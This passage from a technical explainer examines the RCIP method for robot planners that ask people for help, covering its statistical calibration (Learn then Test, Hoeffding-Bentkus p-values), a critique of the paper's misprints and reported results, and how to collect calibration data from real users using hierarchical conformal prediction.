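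RCIP has a second adjustable number, the *temperature*. The software divides the predictor's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into confidences. A low temperature widens the gaps between the intents' confidences, and a high one narrows them. At a temperature of 0.5, the carrot's three confidences of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 become 0.25, 0.18 and 0.57. The vegetable bin now has a total of 0.43 and the orange bin 0.57, so the action with the highest confidence has changed from the vegetable bin to the orange bin.

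If every intent has its own action, the temperature can't change how the actions rank within a scenario. It still affects how confidences compare across scenarios, which matters because one threshold applies to all of them. At a very low temperature, whether an action passes the threshold in effect depends on how close its confidence is to the leading action's. With a temperature of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.0005, for example, the robot keeps a second action only if its original confidence was at least 93% of the leader's.

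RCIP pairs each intent on its fixed list with an action that the planner has already computed. This avoids a weakness of planners that write their own options, which can be ambiguous or refer to missing objects. In one test by Lidard and colleagues, a person asks the robot to put a pan with the pot when two bins contain a pot. The plan "put the pan with the pot" is correct but does not specify which bin to use. They also asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images, for five places to put a carrot, and some of its answers mentioned objects that were not on the table. However, RCIP requires engineers to think of every relevant intent beforehand.

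### Learn then Test

A *setting* is a threshold paired with a temperature. Lidard and colleagues try 10,000 settings (2,000 thresholds at each of five temperatures) on the same 400 calibration scenarios. Some settings will look good by luck, so they can't just keep the best one. RCIP addresses this problem with Learn then Test, a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2021.

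For each setting, the engineers test the null hypothesis that the setting's risk is above alpha. If the calibration data contradict this hypothesis strongly enough, the engineers reject it, which certifies the setting. The loss is usually miscoverage, which is 1 if the robot's set omits the right action and 0 otherwise. For tasks with several steps, RCIP scores the whole episode by its worst step, as KnowNo does.

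The strength of the evidence is a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were alpha or higher. RCIP uses the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of two such bounds. If r is the observed average loss over n scenarios and r is below alpha, then

p = the smaller of exp(−n · h) and e · P(B ≤ nr),

where h = r ln(r/alpha) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − alpha)), e is 2.718, and B is the number of errors in n independent scenarios that each have an error probability of alpha. If nr is not a whole number, the engineers round it up.

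If a setting misses the right action in 40 of 400 scenarios and alpha is 15%, the observed risk r is 0.10 and h is 0.0109. The first bound is exp(−4.36), or 0.0128. A robot with a true risk of 15% would make 40 or fewer errors with a probability of 0.00214, and multiplying by 2.718 gives a second bound of 0.0058. The p-value is the smaller bound, 0.0058. If this were the only test, the engineers could certify the setting at delta = 0.01. They could also certify a setting with 41 errors, but not one with 42, whose p-value is 0.0148. The exact binomial test in the first section allowed 43 errors. This formula is stricter because it works for any loss between 0 and 1, including graded losses.

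With 10,000 settings, a p-value of 0.01 is no longer convincing. A simple correction divides delta by the number of tests, so each setting needs a p-value of one in a million or less. Only settings with 27 or fewer errors would pass, and the robot would have to ask very many questions to make so few errors.

*Fixed-sequence testing* is much less conservative. Before looking at the calibration data, the engineers order the settings, for example from the lowest threshold, which makes the robot ask most, to the highest. They test each in turn at the full delta and stop at the first one that fails. They can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most delta, no matter how many settings come after it.

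The engineers can also start from several places in the list if they divide delta by the number of starting points. With five starting points, one for each temperature, each test would have to reach 0.002, and settings with up to 37 errors would pass. With probability at least 1 − delta, every surviving setting meets the risk limit. The user can therefore compare these settings on the calibration data and choose the one with the fewest questions, without further correction. If no setting survives, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the engineers need a better predictor, more scenarios or a less strict limit.

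Two misprints could mislead anyone who implements this from the paper. Lidard and colleagues' proceedings paper and preprint both give the first bound with the larger of r and alpha instead of the smaller. As printed, the formula gives a p-value of about one in a million to a setting with 100 errors in 400, and so certifies a 25% error rate as under 15%. The printed update rule for fixed-sequence testing also omits the instruction to stop after a failed test, although the proof depends on stopping.

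### A limit on questions

RCIP limits questions by treating them as a second risk, with a loss of 1 if the robot asks and 0 if it does not. Each setting has two p-values, one for errors and one for questions, and the engineers use the larger. They need no extra correction for having two limits, because a bad setting violates at least one limit, and the p-value for that limit is unlikely to be small.

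As with errors, the observed rate of asking has to be well below the limit. With delta at 0.01 and a single test, certifying that the robot asks in at most 30% of scenarios requires a setting that asks in no more than 95 of the 400 scenarios.

A higher threshold leaves fewer actions in the set, so the robot asks fewer questions but the set omits the right action more often. Settings therefore fail the test for questions when the threshold is too low and the test for errors when it is too high. Any settings that pass both tests lie in between, so the engineers need several starting points along the range of thresholds. When Lidard and colleagues tightened the limits on both errors and questions in a simulated driving task, the number of settings that passed both tests fell to zero.

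There is a simple reason why some pairs of limits are impossible. When the robot does not ask, it takes its favourite action, which is right or wrong regardless of the threshold. Questions can only help in episodes where the robot asks one. So, as long as the temperature does not change the favourite action,

success rate ≤ success rate without questions + share of episodes with a question.

In the driving task, a robot that never asked questions succeeded in 59% of episodes. Reaching 85% success therefore requires asking in at least 26% of episodes, whatever the threshold. The person in the opening illustration, who accepts 20% failures and 10% questions, needs a robot that is right at least 70% of the time without asking. In the four main experiments, the robot was right without asking between 40% and 61% of the time.

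The statistical margins raise the help limit. With 400 scenarios and a single test, the engineers can certify the 15% error limit only if the set contains the right action in at least 359 scenarios. If the driving robot is right by itself in 236, or 59%, it has to ask in at least 123. With 123 questions in 400 scenarios, the lowest help limit the engineers can certify is about 37%. More calibration data would bring that limit closer to 26%, but only a better predictor would get the help rate below 26%.

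### After a wrong action

In tasks with several steps, RCIP's calibration episodes all follow the correct path, as KnowNo's do. This weakens the limits on other risks, but not the limit on errors. A robot that has driven into the wrong hallway may come too close to the person or ask more questions than we would expect from the calibration episodes.

Lidard and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst. Let alpha_1 be the limit on miscoverage and alpha_k the calibrated limit on some other unwanted event, such as asking for help. The event can happen in an episode where the robot stays on the correct path, which has a probability of at most alpha_k, or in one where it has left that path, which has a probability of at most alpha_1. The total is at most

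alpha_k + alpha_1.

For the driving robot, a 37% limit on asking for help on the correct path and a 15% limit on errors add up to a guarantee that the robot will ask in at most 52% of new episodes. The actual rate is probably lower, because most mistakes will not lead to a question. The robot also leaves the correct path only if its set omits the right action and it doesn't ask, which happens less often than the omission alone.

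A user who wants an overall limit on questions has to subtract the error limit, alpha_1, before calibrating. To promise questions in at most 30% of episodes with an error limit of 15%, for example, engineers calibrate questions to 15%. Lidard and colleagues say engineers should calibrate to zero if the subtraction gives a negative number. This does not work, because the sum of alpha_1 and the calibrated limit can never fall below alpha_1, and no finite sample can certify a risk of exactly zero. A user who tolerates errors in 15% of episodes and questions in 10% therefore cannot get this guarantee for a task with several steps. The user would have to make the error limit stricter, which leads to more questions.

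### Four experiments

Lidard and colleagues tested RCIP in two simulations and two tasks with real robot arms. All four used 400 calibration scenarios and a delta of 0.01. Collecting the calibration data for the hardware tasks took about 8 hours, or 72 seconds per scenario.

In *Hallway Navigation*, two simulated cars start at opposite ends of a room and have to swap sides through five parallel hallways, each wide enough for one car. The human picks a hallway without announcing it. Ten times per episode, the robot predicts the choice from the movements of both cars, and it may ask the human which hallway they chose.

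*Social Navigation* takes place in Habitat, a photorealistic simulator of homes. Each scene contains up to ten objects, such as crackers and cans of soup. A four-legged robot accompanies a simulated person, who picks a new object to go to at regular intervals. At six points in the episode, the robot predicts which object the person wants. It must be useful without coming within one metre of the person. For both simulations, the team trained a predictor on 10,000 random scenarios, separate from the calibration set.

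In *Open-Category Sorting*, the task from the carrot example, a robot arm puts objects into three bins that already contain examples of the person's sorting rule. GPT-4V, which has not been trained for the task, uses pictures of the bins and the object to assign a confidence to each bin.

In *Bimanual Sorting*, a person hands over one object, such as a frying pan or a plush toy, for one of two robot arms to place in one of five bins. Two bins may contain the same kind of thing, each arm can reach only some bins, and the instruction may be as vague as "sort the object". The person could have any combination of one or more bins in mind, so there are 31 possible intents.

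The table gives each task's success rate, followed by the share of episodes in which the robot asked at least one question. Simple Set is the uncalibrated rule from the KnowNo tests. Under Entropy Set, which is also uncalibrated, the robot acts on the best option when the predictor's overall uncertainty is low, and otherwise keeps every option and asks.

| Method | Hallway (target 85%) | Social Navigation (target 85%) | Open-Category Sorting (target 75%) | Bimanual Sorting (target 75%) |
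|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% / 27% | 86% / 0% | 76% / 87% | 75% / 85% |
| KnowNo | 87% / 58% | 88% / 58% | 75% / 98% | 75% / 93% |
| Simple Set | 86% / 54% | 86% / 56% | 76% / 100% | 75% / 95% |
| Entropy Set | 61% / 3% | 79% / 38% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 88% |
| No questions | 59% / 0% | 61% / 0% | 58% / 0% | 40% / 0% |

Lidard and colleagues conclude that RCIP reduces human help by 8 to 58% compared with KnowNo, though these figures are percentage points. The large reductions come from the simulations. On the real robot arms, the reduction is 11 points in one task and 8 in the other, and the robot still asks for help in more than four out of five episodes.

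For Bimanual Sorting, the arms also carried out the plans in 30 test scenarios. About 20 succeeded with RCIP, 18 with KnowNo and 8 without questions. The two-trial difference between RCIP and KnowNo is far too small to show which is better, but the evidence that asking questions helps is much clearer.

### Where the intents came from

The theorem allows an unknown population of partners, but the experiments did not sample one. The simulations chose each intent at random. Every hallway was equally likely in each episode, and in Social Navigation every object was equally likely to be the person's first goal. Real drivers would probably prefer the nearest hallway, and people putting away shopping would not pick the next item at random. The homes also varied little, since the robot and the person met in only three of the 211 scenes in Habitat's collection.

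In the hardware tasks, the variation came from the design of the experiment. Each bin in Open-Category Sorting followed one of ten predefined groupings, including fruit, cookware, sauces and the colour red. Bimanual Sorting randomised the object, the person's position at the table, the contents of two of the bins and which of eight instructions the person gave. The guarantee therefore covers new combinations of these factors, but not households that group objects in other ways or phrase their requests differently.

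Lidard and colleagues designed their calibration and test scenarios to be independent and identically distributed, as in the KnowNo experiments. They expect future robots to collect calibration data by interacting with their end users, but they did not try this.

The team further simplified the driving task by training the policies of the human's car and the robot's car together, so the robot meets a partner that learned to drive alongside it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that real people may also change their behaviour when the robot's policy changes, which can invalidate an earlier guarantee.

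### Checking the reported numbers

The limit on what questions can achieve also lets readers check the results, since the reported success rate should not exceed the success rate without questions plus the share of episodes with a question. The table below includes the main experiments and a repeat of Hallway Navigation in which Lidard and colleagues used a better predictor, which they call model 2.

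| Task | Success without questions | Episodes with a question | Highest possible success | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, model 1 | 59% | 27% | 86% | 86% |
| Hallway, model 2 | 68% | 4% | 72% | 87% |
| Social Navigation | 61% | 0% | 61% | 86% |
| Open-Category Sorting | 58% | 87% | 100% | 76% |
| Bimanual Sorting | 40% | 85% | 100% | 75% |

The hardware results easily pass this check, but the Social Navigation result exceeds the maximum by 25 points. According to the table, the robot succeeded in 86% of episodes while almost never asking, and a robot that was not allowed to ask succeeded in 61%.

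One possible explanation is that rescaling changed the robot's top-ranked action, as it did with the carrot. In Social Navigation, several objects can be in the same room, so different intents can lead to the same action, and a new temperature could change which room has the highest total. To explain the result, though, this change would have to turn at least a quarter of all episodes from failures into successes. A robot that used the same temperature but could not ask questions would then do just as well, so the improvement would not come from asking. Lidard and colleagues attribute the lower help rate to the temperature and to intents that share an action, but they do not discuss the higher success rate.

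Earlier results don't have this problem. In a workshop paper on the same system, Lidard and colleagues reported the same 86% success rate for navigation in Habitat, but with questions in 34% of episodes and a 73% success rate without questions. Between the first version of the full paper, from March 2024, and the proceedings, they reduced the calibration set from 500 scenarios to 400 and widened the temperature range from 0.2–1 to 0.001–10. The wider range could produce a setting at which the robot asks less, but it does not explain why the robot without questions became worse, or how RCIP kept its success rate with almost no help. The project page describes the method but explains neither.

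Hallway model 2 exceeds its maximum by 15 points. Here, too, the robot's favourite action could have changed if the robot can respond in the same way to several of the human's choices, but Lidard and colleagues do not report that this happened. Model 1 exactly reaches its maximum, which would require every question to fall in an episode that the robot would otherwise have failed. This is possible in principle, but it would be surprising from a robot that asks because it is unsure. With the same predictor, KnowNo asked in 58% of episodes and gained 28 points.

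The help rates per step are also puzzling. In Open-Category Sorting, RCIP asked in 87% of episodes and at 93% of steps, but if all episodes have the same length, the share of steps with a question cannot exceed the share of episodes with one. In Hallway Navigation, both rates are 27%, so a robot that asked in an episode would have asked at all ten steps, even though the person had already named the hallway and did not change it.

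"Success" seems to have a narrower meaning in these tables than in the description of the policy. Simple Set asked at every step of Open-Category Sorting and still failed in 24% of episodes, though a robot that always asks should never fail if the person always reveals their true intent. The figures would make sense if an episode counts as a success only when the robot's set contained the right action at every step. In that case, a robot that follows RCIP's rule and asks for the person's intent directly would do better than the table suggests. The maximum in the check above stays the same under this definition, because a set with a single action is right only when the robot's top-ranked action is right.

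Finally, RCIP's success rates are closer to their targets than certified settings should produce. At delta = 0.01, a setting passes the test for a 15% limit only if it makes at most 41 errors in 400, so it should succeed in about 90% of new episodes. A setting that passes for a 25% limit should succeed in about 81%. RCIP's four success rates are all within about one point of 85% or 75%. Lidard and colleagues explain that they held miscoverage equal across methods to compare help rates, so the tables may show settings matched for that comparison. If so, a robot with certified settings would ask for help more often than the tables indicate.

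These problems affect how much help RCIP can be expected to save, but not the theorem, which follows from its assumptions regardless of the experimental results. The 58-point reduction in Social Navigation should not be relied on until someone explains or reproduces it, and the 31-point reduction in Hallway Navigation is also doubtful. The smaller reductions on the real arms are more credible, especially the 8-point reduction in Bimanual Sorting, where each episode has only one step and so the problem with per-step help rates cannot arise.

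### What RCIP assumes about the arm and the person

Lidard and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not guarantee low-level control. If the robot chooses the right bin but drops the object on the way, the calibration episodes don't cover that situation, and the guarantee no longer applies. In Bimanual Sorting, the planned success rate was 75% and about 67% of the 30 physical trials succeeded, but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 83%. The team hopes to include failures of low-level control in future calibration.

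They also assume that a person's intent comes from a finite list and that the person can state it when the robot asks. Someone who sorts by habit may know where the carrot goes without being able to name the rule. This matters little in the three-bin task, where pointing to a bin is enough, but it matters more when the list contains 31 combinations of bins.

RCIP also assumes that the human and the robot act in good faith. Lidard and colleagues leave uncooperative people and robots that work around more than one person to future research. The guarantee therefore does not cover a family whose members use two different sorting rules, even if each member would give a clear answer when asked separately.

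## Collecting calibration scenarios from end users

In the KnowNo and RCIP experiments, engineers made up the human partners' intents, but both teams expect later robots to learn them from users. Ren and colleagues (KnowNo) imagine one user at home who states their true intentions, while Lidard and colleagues (RCIP) write of "an end user (or set of users)". Whether the intents come from one user or a set of users determines whom the guarantee covers.

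In a hypothetical case, the makers of the tidying robot recruit 20 people, each of whom has the robot do 20 tasks at home. Each task is to put away one object from one table. This gives 400 scenarios, as many as KnowNo and RCIP used. Unless a source is named, the numbers in this case are assumed or calculated from those assumptions.

### What each person has to supply

The engineers need the context, true intent and correct action for every task. The robot records the context: a picture of the table and bins, the object in its gripper, and the exact words of the instruction. It should keep the raw picture and text as well as the predictor's confidences, so the engineers can recompute the scores if they change the predictor.

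Only the person can supply the intent, for example "all vegetables together". The robot should ask for it before showing its own guess, because people may go along with a plausible suggestion. The correct action is to put the object in the bin where it belongs. The person can point to that bin, or a planner can derive it from the intent, as in RCIP. Recording both the intent and the bin the person points to allows a simple consistency check. Someone who says "all vegetables together" and then points to the toy bin for a carrot has probably misspoken or misunderstood the question.

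A KnowNo label marks one of the options the language model wrote for that scene. If a new model writes different options, someone must relabel the scene, but an engineer who knows the person's intent can do this without another visit. RCIP's labels refer to a fixed list of intents, so they still work with a new predictor.

The engineers also need to record who did each task and in what order. If they remove names for privacy, they should keep a code for each person, because the methods below depend on knowing which scenarios came from the same person.

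During the collection, a person has to answer every scenario, including those the robot would have handled alone. In tasks with several steps, the person has to correct the robot at each step, because the calibration episodes follow the correct path.

At RCIP's hardware pace of 72 seconds per scenario, 20 tasks take 24 minutes per person, or 8 hours for 20 people. If a technician also spends an hour per home on travel, set-up and explanation, the total rises to 28 hours. Visiting 400 homes for one task each would take 408 hours, so a company has a strong incentive to recruit few people and give each of them many tasks.

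### Four hundred scenarios that count as sixty

These 400 scenarios are not independent. If the robot fails with someone once, that person may well have an unusual rule, so the robot is more likely to fail with them again. Suppose the robot fails in 15% of tasks overall, and the correlation between the losses in two tasks from one person is 0.3. After one failure, the probability that the robot fails at another of that person's tasks is 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 40%, compared with 15% for a new person.

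The effect on the sample follows from adding up variances. Let σ² be the variance of the loss in one task, m the number of tasks per person and ρ the correlation. The sum of one person's losses has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², so its variance is

mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With independent tasks, it would be mσ². Statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the *effective sample* is 400/6.7, or about 60. For estimating the failure rate in the whole population, 20 people with 20 tasks each are about as informative as 60 people with one task each. The standard error of an observed 15% failure rate rises from 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points.

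The table compares other ways to collect the data, with the same correlation and the same costs.

| People | Tasks each | Design effect | Effective sample | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.7 | 60 | 28 |
| 20 | 100 | 30.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 40 | 10 | 3.7 | 108 | 48 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.9 | 211 | 108 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 408 |

Collecting 1,600 more scenarios from the same 20 people adds only about five to the effective sample size. However many tasks they do, that size cannot exceed 67, the number of people divided by the correlation between scenarios from the same person. Given the time needed here for each person and task, about 11 tasks per person give the most information per hour.

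The same ceiling applies to much larger collections. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* has 110,000 examples from 72 users. At a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about 240 independent scenarios for a statement about new users.

The correlation depends on the robot and the task, and the engineers would have to estimate it from their data. If it were 0.05, the 400 scenarios would have an effective sample size of 205. In the first section's example, the robot failed in 6% of scenarios with most partners and in 96% with the tenth of partners who sorted by colour. Those failure rates correspond to a correlation of 0.57 and an effective sample size of 34.

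Treating scenarios from the same person as independent overstates the guarantee. For 400 independent scenarios, KnowNo uses the 357th smallest score as its cut-off, which leaves at most a 1% chance (delta = 0.01) that the error rate exceeds 15%. If 20 people supply 20 scenarios each, and scenarios from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, a rough normal approximation puts that chance at about one in six.

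### Three promises from the same data

How much the correlation matters depends on what the engineers want to promise. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) distinguishes predicting another observation of a person already in the data from predicting an observation of a new person. The engineers may also want to promise something about the current users as a group.

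A household with its own robot cares about the same person's next task. The simplest valid method uses only that person's 20 scores, not those of the other 19 people. For a 15% risk limit, the cut-off is the 18th smallest of the 20. This requires the person's tasks to be exchangeable, so their sorting rule must not change over time. For about one person in eleven, the 20 tasks would happen to be easy enough to leave the robot's true error rate above 25%. To guarantee one person the 15% limit with delta at 0.01, the engineers need at least 29 of that person's tasks, which take about 35 minutes to collect.

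When the 20 residents of a care home share a robot, the guarantee needs to cover a new task from any of them. If they all use the robot equally often, the engineers can pool the 400 scores and use the 341st as the cut-off, as they would with independent scenarios. This works because a resident's new task is statistically interchangeable with that resident's 20 earlier ones. The new score therefore exceeds the cut-off no more often than a recorded score exceeds a cut-off computed from the other 399, which happens for at most 60 of the 400. Correlation among a resident's scores doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because every resident it covers is in the sample. However, the guarantee is an average over residents, so the robot may still serve one of them badly.

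A company that sells the robot wants a guarantee that covers new people, and the 400 scenarios provide much weaker support for that. The table shows the cut-off each guarantee requires at a 15% limit and the lowest limit for which a finite cut-off exists. All three guarantees are marginal, without a delta.

| Promise | Scores used | Cut-off for a 15% limit | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
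| Same person's next task | That person's 20 | 18th of 20 | 4.8% |
| New task from one of the 20 people | All 400 | 341st of 400 | 0.25% |
| Task from a new person | All 400, grouped by person | 357th of 400 | 4.8% |

Dunn and colleagues also tried to improve predictions for a known person by moving the estimate of that person's average toward the group average. In simulations, this gave smaller prediction sets when observations varied much more within a person than between people. It didn't reduce the number of observations the person had to supply.

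Some customers fall between these cases, such as a new owner who has labelled five tasks. Those five alone can't support a limit below 1/6, or 16.7%. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a framework by Dobriban and Yu (2025) that includes predictions for a group when only some of its outcomes have been observed, as with this owner.

### Conformal prediction with people as the unit

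Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, replace the assumption that scenarios are exchangeable with one that fits repeated tasks from the same person. Under *hierarchical exchangeability*, the joint distribution stays the same if people are swapped along with all their tasks, or if any one person's tasks are reordered. It may change if single tasks are swapped between people. The data from the 20 people meet this condition if the company draws them at random from its future customers and each person's tasks come in no particular order.

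Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), gives every person the same total weight. To see why the cut-off in the table works, suppose the new customer also did 20 tasks, giving 420 scores from 21 people. The customer's first task is equally likely to have any of the 420 ranks, so it is among the 357 lowest with probability 357/420, or exactly 85%. The engineers don't have the customer's 20 scores, so they assume the worst and place all of them above the 400 they do have. This can only raise the cut-off, so the 357th lowest of the 400 known scores is high enough.

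When 20 people supply the 400 scenarios, the usual cut-off for 400 independent scenarios, the 341st score, guarantees only 341/420, or 81%, for a new person. HCP's cut-off is the one KnowNo uses with 400 independent scenarios to get 85% at delta = 0.01, but with 400 questions from 20 people it gives only the weaker marginal guarantee.

If people do different numbers of tasks, HCP divides each person's weight among their tasks, so someone who enjoys the robot and does 200 tasks has no more influence than someone who does five.

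Dunn and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler method, which draws one task at random from each person and discards the rest. The remaining 20 scores are exchangeable in the ordinary sense, and the cut-off for a 15% limit is the 18th smallest. But the result depends on which tasks are drawn. When they repeated the draw 1,000 times on one simulated data set, with 100 people and 100 observations each, the lower end of a 90% prediction interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7.

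Averaging over many such draws makes the result more stable. Dunn and colleagues proved only that the error rate is then at most twice the target, so a 15% target guaranteed an error rate of no more than 30%. Lee and colleagues later proved that the method meets the original target if the numbers of tasks per person are also exchangeable. With many draws, the method comes close to HCP.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with a coverage target of 80%. With 10 people in the calibration set and two observations each, simple pooling covered 76.6% of new cases, using one observation per person covered 81.8%, and HCP covered 85.5%. With 50 people and five observations each, coverage was 79.5%, 80.5% and 81.3%, respectively. Pooling thus falls below the target mainly when there are few people, while HCP's guarantee requires larger prediction sets.

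Dunn and colleagues also used data from real people, though not from robot users. In a sleep study, 18 commercial drivers slept only three hours a night for up to nine nights and took reaction tests every day. The task was to predict the reaction times of a driver not in the data. Several drivers had unusually large or small prediction errors on all their days, and data from a tidying robot's users would probably be correlated in the same way. With a coverage target of 85%, pooling achieved 83%, using one observation per driver achieved 89%, and averaging over 100 draws achieved 91%. Eighteen drivers are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the pattern matches the simulations.

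### The floor at one in 21

One score from each of 20 people cannot support a risk limit below 1/21, or 4.8%, for a new person. The new person has a 1/21 chance of being the hardest of the 21, and the recorded scores don't show how hard that person might be. For a lower limit, the cut-off would have to be the 21st smallest of 20 scores. No such score exists, so the cut-off is infinite and the robot asks about every object. Dunn and colleagues state that, for the sets to be useful, the number of people must be greater than 1/alpha − 1, where alpha is the risk limit. A 1% limit therefore takes about 100 people.

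More tasks per person don't lower this floor. In HCP, the missing customer accounts for 20 of 420 scores, or 1/21 of the total weight. If everyone did 1,000 tasks, the customer would account for 1,000 of 21,000, the same share. The floor is unavoidable because a distribution-free method must also work in a population where each person is perfectly consistent. In that population, all of one person's tasks have the same score, so the 400 scores contain only 20 different values.

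A calibration-conditional guarantee for new people requires even more participants. A robot that always fails with 15% of people and never with the others has a 0.85^20, or 3.9%, chance of making no errors with 20 randomly chosen people. Because this exceeds delta = 0.01, the engineers can't certify a 15% limit for new people even if the robot makes no mistakes in all 400 scenarios. The lowest limit they could certify is 20.6%. To certify 15%, they need at least 29 people, the same as the number of independent scenarios required in the first section.

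RCIP has the same problem. Its test works for any loss between 0 and 1, so the engineers can use each person's average loss as one observation and apply the test to 20 observations instead of 400. Even with no errors, the p-value is 0.039, above 0.01, so RCIP can't certify any setting.

### Why no guarantee covers every individual

Buyers may well think a 15% limit applies to them individually. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that even applied research papers sometimes describe marginal guarantees as "personalized" or "individualized".

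No useful guarantee can hold for every partner without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to several earlier works, including one by Barber and co-authors from 2021. It holds because two different populations can produce the same calibration data.

If a method guarantees 85% coverage for every new person, whatever the population, its prediction sets will be of little use even to ordinary customers. If one person in 100,000 in any population is replaced with someone who keeps carrots in the toy bin, a sample of 20 people has only about a 0.02% chance of including a replacement. The method therefore almost always receives the same data as before and produces the same prediction sets. But the guarantee also covers the replacements, so even in the original population, the set for the carrot must include the toy bin at least 85% of the time, give or take 0.02%. The same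 argument applies to every other bin.

Lee and colleagues show that the result still holds when repeated tasks give many observations per person, as long as the new person is not in the data and people vary continuously. When the answer is a number instead of a bin, the prediction interval must be infinitely wide.

The guarantee about the same person's next task doesn't contradict this, because that person has supplied their own data. But it is still an average over their tasks, so the robot may handle their weekday tables well and fail on most of their party tables.

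Engineers can avoid the impossibility result by assuming something about how people differ, for example that their habits follow a bell curve. The guarantee then depends on how accurate that assumption is. Without such an assumption, they can give guarantees about groups of people or limit how unevenly errors are distributed.

#### Limits for groups

Engineers can set separate limits for different groups, such as households with and without children, but each group needs its own data (see the first section). When each person counts as one sample, a 15% limit for new members of a group requires at least six participants from that group, because 1/7 is below 15% and 1/6 is above it. Twenty participants are therefore enough for at most three groups. With delta at 0.01, each group needs 29 participants, so three groups need 87.

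The engineers also have to choose the groups before they look at the scores. If they search for groups in which the robot happened to do well, the limits will be too optimistic. Within each group, the limit is again an average, so a parent with an unusual rule gets no more protection than before.

#### Limiting how uneven the errors are

Lee and colleagues propose another compromise, which limits the average of the squared error rate instead of the average error rate. Squaring gives extra weight to people with whom the robot fails often. Lee and colleagues state the method for repeated outcomes of one fixed input, but the same reasoning applies if we replace the input with a person whose tasks are independent draws.

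The method needs at least two tasks per person. If the robot's error rate with a person is 30%, it fails two independent tasks with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so pairs of tasks can be used to estimate squared error rates. The engineers take the lower score from each pair and choose a cut-off that few of these lower scores exceed.

With a 15% limit, the average squared error rate can be at most 0.15², or 0.0225. At most one person in nine can then have an error rate above 45%, compared with one in three if only the ordinary average is limited to 15%. The colour-sorters in the first section, who make up a tenth of all partners, could face an average error rate of at most 47% instead of 96%.

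This takes at least 44 people with two tasks each. With 20 people, the lowest limit the method can support is 21.8%. It may also lead to many more questions. In a simulation where some cases were much harder than others, Lee and colleagues had to halve the average error rate, from 20% to 10%, to meet the target for the squares. When they used a score that accounted for each case's difficulty, the stronger guarantee had almost no downside. For the tidying robot, the equivalent would be a predictor that is less confident in unusual households.

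### Who volunteers

All these guarantees for new people assume that the company draws its 20 participants at random from its future customers. In practice, it can only recruit people who agree to let a robot and a technician into their home. They may be tidier or more patient than other customers, or better at explaining what they want.

Suppose 30% of customers would volunteer, and the robot fails in 10% of volunteers' tasks and 25% of other customers' tasks. The calibration data would show a 10% failure rate, but the rate among all customers would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 25% = 20.5%. Collecting data from more of these volunteers would make the 10% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20.5%.

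Without knowledge of the people who decline, the engineers have to allow for the worst case, in which the robot always fails with them. If a share v of customers would volunteer and the risk among volunteers is at most alpha, the overall risk is at most

v × alpha + (1 − v).

With alpha at 15%, v must be at least 94% to keep the overall risk below 20%. Few recruitment campaigns reach that share. A company could draw names at random from its list of buyers and pay them well enough that most accept, or it could offer the guarantee only to customers who resemble the volunteers in ways it can check. Owners who calibrate their own robots avoid the problem, because the sample and the guarantee then apply to the same person.

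### Wrong answers and tired people

The proofs assume that the recorded answer is correct. The set contains the recorded answer with probability at least 1 − alpha. If people give the wrong answer in a fraction eta of scenarios, and would do so equally often in new ones, the set misses the true answer with probability at most alpha + eta. If alpha is 15% and eta is 5%, the risk could be as high as 20%, not counting mistakes people make when the deployed robot asks for help.

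Whether the risk rises depends on the kind of mistake. Random slips mostly make the robot more cautious. Suppose people point to the wrong bin in 20 of the 400 scenarios, and the predictor rightly has little confidence in those bins. Those 20 scores are then among the highest and push the cut-off up. The cut-off, which is the 341st score, now covers 341 of the 380 scenarios with correct answers, so the robot misses the right bin in about 10% of cases instead of 15%, but it asks more questions. With 60 such slips, the cut-off is the score of a wrong answer, and the robot keeps almost every option.

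People's mistakes are more dangerous when they match the robot's guess. Suppose people accept the robot's wrong first suggestion in 20 of the most difficult scenarios. Scores that should have been among the highest are now among the lowest, so the cut-off falls. The robot would miss the true answer in about 79 of the 400 scenarios, or 20%, while the miss rate measured from the calibration data would still be 15%. The robot should therefore hide its guess until the person has answered.

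Repeating a few tasks gives a rough estimate of how often people make mistakes. If everyone repeats two tasks, the engineers get 40 pairs of answers. With random errors in 5% of answers, about four pairs (10%) would disagree. The repeats add less than three minutes per person. The engineers should leave the second answers out of the calibration set. Repeating tasks won't reveal when someone gives the same false answer twice, such as a person who says that all plastic goes into the recycling but actually throws most of it away.

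Fatigue can produce both kinds of mistake. Someone who answers carefully for ten minutes may then start pointing at the nearest bin or saying yes to whatever the robot proposes. The deployed robot will handle one table an evening, so answers from the end of a 24-minute session may not represent daily use well. The engineers could instead collect one task an evening for 20 evenings, which matches daily use better but takes almost three weeks, during which people may change their habits.

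People who stop early can violate hierarchical exchangeability, which requires every order of a person's tasks to be equally likely. The number of tasks can vary from person to person, and can even depend on how difficult the person is for the robot. But if people quit right after the robot has put a glass in the toy bin, their worst task always comes last. To avoid this, the engineers can agree on a number of tasks with each person beforehand, and treat those who leave early as missing people who may differ from the rest.

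### Tuning and calibrating on different people

Teams with expensive data from real homes will want to use it for everything, including writing prompts, choosing a temperature and setting the threshold. But fitting and calibrating on the same scenarios invalidates the proof, as explained earlier. When tasks repeat, teams also have to split the data carefully.

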